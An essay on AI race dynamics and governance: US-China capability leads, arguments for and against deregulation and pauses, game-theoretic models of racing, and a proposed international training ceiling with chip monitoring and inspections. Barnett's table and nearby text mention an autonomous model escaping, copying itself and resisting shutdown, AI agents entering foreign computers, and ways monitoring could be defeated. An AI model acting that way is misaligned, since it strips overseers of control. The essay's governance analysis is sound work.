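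The subtraction also assumes that a follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3's capabilities come partly from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leader slows down, a developer who relies on distillation has less to copy. Suppose each month of delay in the leading country also delays its rival by half a month. A twelve-month delay then shortens the lead by only six months, and a country that started eight months ahead would still be two months ahead. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

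Developers of closed models can monitor their users and ban some of them, but nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. AISI therefore treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare for cyberattacks. If the gap is four to seven months, defenders have that long to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable open one. If developers of closed models slowed by three months and developers of open models didn't, defenders would have only one to four months.

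Falling behind matters less in itself for the risk of losing control of AI. It increases that risk if the rival that takes the lead is less careful, or if the prospect of winning makes the rival hurry. A rival that is equally careful and keeps its previous pace would create about the same danger as the country it overtook, only later.

### Whether a short lead is a reason to deregulate

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, cited Kimi K3's performance to argue for a hands-off approach and warned that the United States could lose the AI race to China. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that short leads are instead a reason to keep safety rules. Giving up those rules for speed makes sense, in Abiri's view, only if three things are true: extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety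 rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing takes away.

His main evidence against a lasting lead is the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put the gap at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025, using scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the February 2025 gap at 0.4%, when DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind an OpenAI model. By March 2026 the gap had grown to 39 points, or 2.7%.

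The percentages are misleading because Arena's scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change the rankings but would reduce the 2.7% gap to 1.6%. The gap in points is more informative. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. The gap in January 2024 was roughly 100 points, or about 64%. American models lost ground, but even in 2024 voters often preferred the Chinese answer.

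Arena also measures which answers people like, and models can be close on that while differing widely on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the American model with the 39-point lead in March 2026, had about three times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task in CAISI's tests, even though DeepSeek V4 is newer. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena scores by adapting models to the site. Abiri's figures therefore understate the American lead, but a lead of about eight months still supports his claim that leads in AI are short.

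A short lead may still be valuable if it comes at the right time. In the AI Futures Project's example, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and a developer that entered it eight months ahead could use much stronger systems than its rivals for most of that period. Abiri accepts that a temporary advantage might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive strategic benefits. He doubts it would, because rivals would soon have the same capabilities and everyone would have fewer safeguards. His argument is strongest against the plan to deregulate first and make AI safe after securing a permanent lead.

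On whether rules slow developers, he points out that China has its own. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for AI services offered to the public, and the search company Baidu had to delay the public release of its chatbot by about six months. Most leading Chinese models have since passed the assessments within weeks. But the rules mainly concern political content and don't limit what a company develops internally.

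Abiri also argues that good regulation can be quick. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But 9.9 months is longer than any AI lead in the table. A review that long before each public release might be tolerable if companies could keep working in the meantime. If they also had to wait before using a model for their own research, the country could lose its lead.

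### Evidence that development moves

Rules can push research abroad. In the 1970s, US rules on genetic engineering required extreme containment for experiments with human DNA. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its attempt to make human insulin to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, which had suitable facilities. The team still worked under strict containment there. A competing team in California used synthetic DNA, which the rules didn't cover, and succeeded first.

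For AI, most of the evidence is threats and plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. It stayed, and later signed the EU's code of practice. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The survey doesn't show how many left, and Britain had no general AI law that could have prompted them to move.

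The data-centre restrictions of 2026 seem to offer a better test, since a data centre can't operate where the law forbids it. In November, voters in many American cities and counties approved measures against data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Some were bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The Cato Institute linked this opposition to Google's announcement of a $15 billion data-centre expansion in Malaysia. But Google has only announced the expansion, and Cato gives no evidence that Google would otherwise have built in the places that voted against data centres.

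A company that can't build a data centre in one Ohio county can build it in another county or state, which leaves the country's total computing power unchanged. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk. That count includes data centres not built for AI, but it suggests that a lot of construction would have to move before local bans affected the national lead. The national ban that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would be far more likely to send construction abroad.

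The Next Web (2026) reports that AI talent migration to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Safety rules are an unlikely cause, because the United States had no frontier AI law for nearly all of that time. Researchers' choice of country can therefore change greatly for other reasons, and this would make the effect of a new rule hard to detect.

There is little evidence so far that AI safety rules have moved development abroad, but such rules have hardly been tested. The laws now in force require plans and reports, and few companies would leave a country to avoid those. A strict limit on training could have a much larger effect.

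How easily developers can escape a limit depends on what it applies to. A ban on building data centres applies to a place, so a company can avoid it by building elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, wherever developers train them, so a company can't avoid it by moving the training. It can still withhold the product, as Meta did in 2024 when it declined to release a new Llama model in the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. Meta's European customers went without the model, but Meta did not have to move its research.

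### Chips that accumulate during a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab stopped. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against such a pause later that year in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected some countries to refuse and wrote that a pause could make later progress more sudden.

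A ban on training doesn't stop factories from making chips, and companies still have a reason to buy them, to serve customers with existing models. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it will have four times as much after a year's pause. Without the pause, it would probably have trained one model with twice the original computing power and then another with four times as much. After the pause, it could go straight to the larger model, and its researchers would never have studied the smaller one.

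The largest possible model is no larger than it would have been on that date without the pause. The added danger comes from the size of the jump from one model to the next, which a government could reduce by lifting the limit gradually. Suppose that after a year's pause it let the computing power of the largest training run double every three months. The limit would catch up with the available chips after another year, and developers would have trained a model at each doubling. But the government would have to keep enforcing the limit through that second year, while companies had idle chips and reason to complain.

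A limit on chips or data centres would avoid some of this problem, because unused computing power wouldn't build up. The Ohio measures work this way on a very small scale. Researchers could still think of more efficient training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended.

### When a delay is worth most

Belrose's other main argument is that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems. Before large language models existed, people who worried about advanced AI had years to develop theories about it, and she thinks they achieved little. A pause might put researchers back in that position. The break-ins of 2026 partly support her view, because they showed how groups of capable agents behave in practice, which nobody could have learned from the models of 2020.

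If she is right, extra research time reduces the danger more when it comes later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of research removes 2% of the remaining danger while systems are weak and 8% once they are nearly dangerous. A three-month delay would then remove about 6% of the danger if it came early and 22% if it came late. A country with an eight-month lead that used three months of it early would have only five left for the later period, when research helps more.

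That period is hard to recognise when it arrives. Progress may be so fast by then that officials take months to agree on what is happening, and Goertzel and Pitt warned in 2012 that governments might start too late. Some preparations also don't require a dangerous system to study. A country can train inspectors, protect models from theft and test its procedures for stopping a training run years in advance. These are good reasons for building the means to slow down early on, even for someone who wants to save most of the delay for later.

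Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a broader case for slowing down in a 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She objected that many people who worried about AI had dismissed the idea as impossible without examining it. She argued that societies have often held back technologies with large economic benefits, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering. She also questioned whether countries face an arms race, since a country gains nothing by winning if the system it builds kills everyone. Her examples show that slowing is possible, but none of those technologies could have let a developer automate its own research and extend its lead.

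### Safety measures that postpone failure

Some philosophers think safety work can be harmful even when it succeeds for a while. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

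Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

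Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people should not adopt such safety measures, but they present this conclusion as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

An optimist would say that failure is not certain because safety might improve faster than the danger grows, but the required improvement is very large. Suppose that without safety measures an early failure kills 10,000 people and no later failure follows, while with them the only possible failure is a later one that kills all eight billion. The measures then reduce expected deaths only if they push the chance of failure below 1 in 800,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can achieve such reliability, since every safeguard depends on fallible officials, programmers and equipment. They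 also argue that doing damage takes much less precision than preventing it. Advanced AI could help with protection too, but if protection fell behind even briefly, that would be enough for a disaster.

Another reply is that we should limit the damage from a failure instead of trying to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that limiting damage depends on the same fallible people and can also postpone failure until AI is more powerful. They allow an exception for measures that both prevent failure and limit its damage, like handles on the rock face that make a fall less likely and help the climber slow herself if she slips.

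The most serious objection is that the calculation above assumes no later disaster follows the one that kills 10,000 people. If developers repair the fault and continue, the world suffers the early disaster and still faces the later one. Withholding safety measures helps only if the early disaster persuades people to stop or to become much more careful. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. But that doesn't explain why the climber would stop after a minor fall, and if she keeps trying as her strength grows, she will reach a fatal height anyway.

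OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and resumed both times, which suggests that small failures lead developers to make repairs rather than stop building more capable systems. A failure that killed 10,000 people would provoke a much stronger response, but nobody knows whether it would last. Deliberately leaving systems unsafe in the hope that a disaster would improve policy would mean accepting that people will die without knowing whether policy would change.

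The argument also does not support unregulated development. It counts against measures that let AI grow more powerful before it fails, such as a test that reassures investors and brings in more money. A limit on how powerful systems may become would reduce the damage from a failure, like stopping the climber at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from the argument.

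## Rivalry and agreement between governments

A limit on how powerful AI may become would have to bind rival countries, and only their governments can agree to one. But governments can also start a race or speed one up. The United States did so at least twice in the twentieth century because its experts were wrong about the enemy.

### Races that began with a mistake

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prompted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom eight months earlier. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project used 0.4% of American economic output.

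Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. The Americans learned this only in late 1944, and they carried on with their own programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he heard that there was no German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan three months later.

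The "missile gap" followed in the late 1950s. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence forecast that they would have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing about how many missiles his factories were producing, and in 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, all at one site. The United States had about forty by then.

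In those years Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He later wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that the new figure contradicted almost every study he had read or worked on. His colleagues were clever and sincere, and believed they were saving the world.

Nobody knows how much difference these mistakes made. Without the fear of Hitler, the bomb might have come several years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union would have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. But Britain was also working on a bomb, and the physics was no secret. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Many American officials did not expect a Soviet bomb until the mid-1950s, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

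The cases are therefore a reason to find out what a rival is doing before starting a crash programme. In AI, part of this is easy because Chinese companies release many of their models, which CAISI can test. It is harder for a foreign government to tell whether China has a secret project or plans to rush to build AI far beyond human ability, and Chinese officials have the same difficulty with the United States.

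### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into about one. The first country to reach that point could gain an overwhelming military advantage. If that country were China, he fears, its rulers could impose a permanent dictatorship on the world.

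He also argues that a long lead would make development safer. A country one or two years ahead could use some of that time to check its systems at the most dangerous stage, whereas a country one or two months ahead would have to keep going. He thinks that once the United States was safely ahead, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for an agreement not to build dangerous systems.

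US officials make a simpler version of this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. CAISI estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead, which is less than Aschenbrenner wants. A government that had justified years of spending by citing the danger of losing would find it hard to announce a slowdown, especially if it could not be sure how far behind its rival was. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after its original purpose had gone.

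### Why critics think racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that understands this has reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by sabotage or even by war. They also warn of loss of control, because a hurried project leaves less time for safety, and of damage to democracy at home, because a system powerful enough to defeat every foreign army could also let its owners ignore courts and voters.

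They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too. Someone who believes this will focus on inspections rather than speed.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against the "entente", a plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a commanding lead in AI and then set terms for everyone else. He objects that the coalition can win only if it can control what it builds, and nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people. His alternative requires little trust at first, because each government has a selfish reason to impose safety standards at home. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants one of its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. The two could then press other countries to adopt similar standards.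 This approach works only while both governments doubt that they could control such a system.

*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely. A country with nuclear-armed submarines, for example, could still retaliate unless the winner's AI could find all of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

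These critics disagree about how much the winner would gain, but either answer is a problem for supporters of racing. A decisive advantage would give rivals a reason to attack before the winner gained it, and a modest one would hardly justify a large risk of catastrophe. The best reply is that a rival may race anyway, in which case a country that held back would face the same risk and also lose the advantage.

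### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow anyone down

That reply has a mathematical form. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models two countries, each deciding whether to deploy advanced AI before the other. The AI has a value V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

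- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it does not affect which is larger. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however severe the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is worth 100, costs 10 and is safe with a probability of 80%.

| Outcome for one country | Catastrophe costs it 1,000 | Catastrophe costs it 2,000 |
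|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −130 | −330 |
| Its rival deploys first | −200 | −400 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both countries would be best off if neither deployed. But if each is certain that the other is about to deploy, going first is better by 70 points in both columns. In this example, a country deploys once the AI is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain only if the AI is worth more than 262.5 in the first column or 512.5 in the second. The "suicide region" runs from 12.5 to this break-even value, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

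Nuclear deterrence differs, Tan argues, because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive.

The result gets worse when each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country puts its own chance of building safe AI at 80% and its rival's at 70%. It then sees a further benefit in going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to the difference multiplied by D, the damage from a catastrophe. The premium grows with D, so the people who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry. If D is 1,000, the premium is 100, enough to make deployment attractive even if the AI had no other value.

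This argument assumes the country is certain that its rival will deploy. If the rival might not, holding back has some chance of leading to the outcome in the last row of the table. In the example, a country should wait if it puts the chance of its rival deploying below 65% when the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, or below 82.5% when it is a loss of 2,000. A worse catastrophe therefore does encourage restraint when the rival's deployment is uncertain. The missile gap matters here because American planners treated a Soviet build-up as nearly certain when it had hardly begun.

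Using another game-theoretic model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached the more hopeful conclusion that mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the countries in their model choose before a race begins, while those in his are already racing. American and Chinese companies are certainly racing, but it is less clear whether their governments are committed to a race for superintelligence. An agreement would be easier to reach before the governments make that commitment.

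Inspections would help for a time in Tan's model, because a country that can see its rival is years from deployment has no reason to rush. But if inspectors report that the rival is nearly ready, the country that is behind might deploy an unsafe system at once. Tan proposes reducing this danger by promising the loser a share of the prize. In the example where the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize's value for the countries to wait as long as is best for them jointly. It is hard to see who would enforce such a promise against a winner as dominant as the one he describes.

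### A ceiling on training

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes an international limit meant to stop a race before anyone gets near deployment. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and he builds on the 2025 proposal for an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence. The limit has five parts:

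- No one may train a model with more than a set amount of computing.
- Every cluster of AI chips above a certain size moves to a monitored data centre, where equipment checks that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training.
- Governments track the production of AI chips, so that new ones go only to monitored centres.
- Governments restrict research that would undermine the ceiling, such as work on more efficient general-purpose AI or on training across many small sites.
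- Each country lets its rivals verify that it is obeying.

The ceiling applies to training because training needs the most hardware. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. People could go on using existing models, so the economy would keep most of what AI already provides. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters as well, and Barnett thinks containing the model might then be too difficult.

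His definition of such a model includes AI that could cause a catastrophe directly, AI that could substantially help build such a system, and AI that somebody could modify to do either. A model that is very good at AI research could count long before it could kill anyone. Anthropic already uses new models to help build the next ones, so under a strict reading the ceiling might have to be near or below the level of current systems.

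### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to impose the ceiling later, though he doesn't ask them to impose it now. He lists fifteen developments that could take that ability away.

| Development | Why it weakens the limit | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving | A dangerous model needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer | Training compute no longer indicates the danger | Almost impossible |
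| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone publishes or steals such a model | Small groups can run it | Almost impossible |
| An autonomous model escapes and copies itself | It may find new computers and resist shutdown | Almost impossible |
| AI chips spread to unknown places | Inspectors can't monitor them | Difficult |
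| Chip production spreads or escapes tracking | New chips may go to secret sites | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | No single site breaks the rules | Difficult |
| Limits on research fail | People keep finding ways under the ceiling | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and investors resist a limit | Difficult |
| War breaks out, or more countries become important in AI | An American-Chinese deal is impossible or not enough | Difficult |
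| Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Rivals stop trusting the inspections | Reversible |
| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against a limit | Reversible |
| Countries refuse inspections | Nobody knows whether a rival is obeying | Reversible |
| Nobody is ready to punish violations | Cheating has no price | Reversible |

The developments reinforce one another. Barnett judges that eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. These eight include two that he calls reversible, defeated monitoring and refused inspections. Even if a government later lets inspectors in, it cannot undo what a developer trained while they were absent.

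Better algorithms are probably the hardest problem. Estimates suggest that they cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model now takes 1,000 times as much computing as a small, unmonitored cluster can provide, the cluster could train one after a little over six years at the slow rate, or after about 20 months at the fast rate. Barnett therefore thinks a limit lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on research, which are much more intrusive than counting chips. He suggests that inspectors could interview researchers regularly. Interviews would become less useful as AI systems took over the research.

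He argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are. No one knows how many missing chips would be too many or, before a developer trains a model, what that model will be able to do. A government that waits for proof may get it too late. He recommends several steps short of a halt: finding existing chips, fitting new ones with devices that report their location, keeping chip production in few places, requiring companies to report what their systems can do, and starting to exchange information with rivals.

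Nearly all of these steps would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or enforce safety rules, which makes the expense easier to defend. Barnett calls the costs relatively small. They may be larger than he suggests, because limiting small buyers' purchases of chips and having them rent computing from large companies instead would give those companies, and the governments supervising them, even more control over who can use advanced AI. It may also already be too late to act, if nobody can tell when the opportunity ends.

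### What inspectors could find

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was an arms control treaty that failed badly on verification. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed it three years after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. It banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the true cause until 1992.

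The Soviet biological weapons programme could stay hidden because a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory. Here too the rival, the United States, wasn't racing, but the treaty gave Soviet leaders no way to check that.

Nuclear agreements did better. The START treaties let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile bases despite deep distrust, and Barnett uses them as his main precedent. But those inspectors were counting large objects at known places, and secret work has been harder to find. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers discovered a large secret programme, part of it at a site that the agency had been visiting. In response, the agency introduced a stronger inspection agreement in 1997.

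AI training resembles both kinds of weapon. The most advanced chips, like nuclear material, come from a handful of factories, and a large data centre uses so much power that satellites and electricity records can help to find it. But the building, like a biological laboratory, reveals little about the work inside, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Inspectors would need equipment that can tell the two uses apart without exposing a country's secrets, and Barnett says this equipment has to advance beyond prototypes. If nobody trusted the equipment, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals check that they are off, but they would lose the income from using them.

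Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips for three months. A country that hid 10,000 chips would need 30 months to train it, which gives inspectors and spies a long time to notice. But if algorithms became three times as efficient over the first year, a run started at the end of that year would take only ten months. The time available to detect cheating depends heavily on whether the limits on research are effective.

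A country can let rivals watch it cut up a missile, but it has no comparable way to show that it has deleted an AI model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training already leaves many copies on different machines.

### What cheating would gain

The reward for cheating also differs from one treaty to another. The first START treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads, so a country that hid 50 more would have added less than 1% to its force. A few weapons missed by inspectors would not have upset the balance. Under a limit on AI training, one hidden run might produce the most capable system in the world. If that system could do AI research, the country that cheated could use it to extend its lead.

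However, a government that cheated would also face the danger. If it had signed because it feared losing control of AI, it would have reason not to build such a system in secret. This offers some protection, but the Soviet Union prepared plague and smallpox as weapons even though both could have spread back to its own people. Officials can persuade themselves that they will handle a danger better than others would, as in the saviour premium.

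An agreement therefore needs a penalty that takes effect before the violator finishes its hidden model. While chip production remains concentrated, other countries could cut off the violator's supply. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases governments might have to disrupt a project by military force. Using force against a nuclear-armed state would risk an existential catastrophe through nuclear war, and the two countries that matter most both have nuclear weapons.

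### Washington and Beijing start talking

The United States and China are a long way from any such agreement, but they began to discuss AI risks in 2026. On September 20, Bessent proposed a system of incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover US controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry later said this round of trade talks included the two countries' first dialogue on AI under that arrangement, according to the state-run Global Times (2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

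After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but said of the name only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Its spokesman also said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

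The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), did not specify which incidents the two sides would report or what they would tell each other. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent opened confidential files in China, as one did in Australia, it would require a warning under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's.

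Triolo also points out that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States still has no federal law requiring this, so its government may have nothing to share.

Even a modest communication channel could reduce the risk of war. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think it was an attack, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms in 1972. But a hotline alone does not slow a race. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said China is behind but close enough to think it can catch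 up.

In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would be a small step towards the information sharing that Barnett recommends, although it need not reveal where either country's data centres are or what its unreleased models can do.

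Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI. The promise addresses the danger of weapons that act faster than commanders can follow. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major action, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

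Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations, but VOA reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at a regional summit in Shenzhen the same week. Under almost any reading, that phrase would include an international limit on AI training.

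The chip dispute worsened at the same time. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on exports of AI chips and on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

These controls help the United States stay ahead, and they may also keep some chips from going where inspectors couldn't find them. But they also make a future agreement harder. Barnett wants buyers to rent computing from large data centres that governments can monitor, and the November rule takes much of that option away from Chinese companies. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy from Nvidia because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, American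 export controls will no longer limit how many chips it has, and a ceiling on training will depend on China letting inspectors into its chip factories.

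## Governments as customers, directors and owners of AI development

A government that promises a rival state it will limit AI training must be able to control its own developers. It can gain that control gradually, through contracts with private companies and orders to them, or all at once, by taking over their work. Either way, the state helps to build advanced AI, and how it would use the technology matters as much as how well it would restrain companies.

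### From contracts to ownership

Governments exercise the mildest form of control over AI companies by signing large contracts with them. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A customer that large can influence what companies build and the terms on which they sell it.

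Security requirements go further because they determine who may work on a model or use it. In June 2026, for example, an export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A government could also direct companies' work, for instance by placing officials inside them or requiring its approval for each large training run. A merged national project would put the frontier developers' staff and chips under one management. With full ownership, the government would take over the companies themselves.

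In soft nationalisation, a government increases its control over private developers without taking ownership of them. The United States has used similar methods in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while investors continued to trade their shares.

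For practical reasons, the US government seems more likely to control AI companies through contracts, inspections and limits on customers than to take them over. Google and Nvidia are worth trillions of dollars, their AI work is tied to the rest of their business, and American officials generally believe that competition between companies keeps the country ahead. If officials can get what they want without buying the companies, they have little reason to buy them. But they want these powers largely to preserve the national lead, so they may never use them to slow developers down.

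American policy has moved unevenly in this direction. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that President Trump set out to free AI from government constraints, but 15 months later his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Models that were very good at finding security flaws had hastened the change. But the order Trump signed in June bars the government from requiring developers to obtain licences. According to the defence news site SOFX, he delayed an earlier version because he feared a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors, and the final order allows 30 days for review.

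Public research projects have been modest too. *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a programme in which the government, technology companies and universities use government data to make scientific discoveries, while the companies remain separate.

### What a single national project would change

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains how a president might start one without buying any company. The Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government sent all the most advanced chips to its own project,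 nobody else in the country could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

The clearest benefit of a single Western project would be an end to the race between domestic companies. In Gan's model, a single lab has no rival to beat and takes the whole hazard into account, so it waits as long as labs under a common rule would. A Chinese project close behind would bring the race back. Two equal labs still have a 53% chance of causing a catastrophe in Gan's main case, so the Western project would need a long lead or an agreement with China to get the full benefit.

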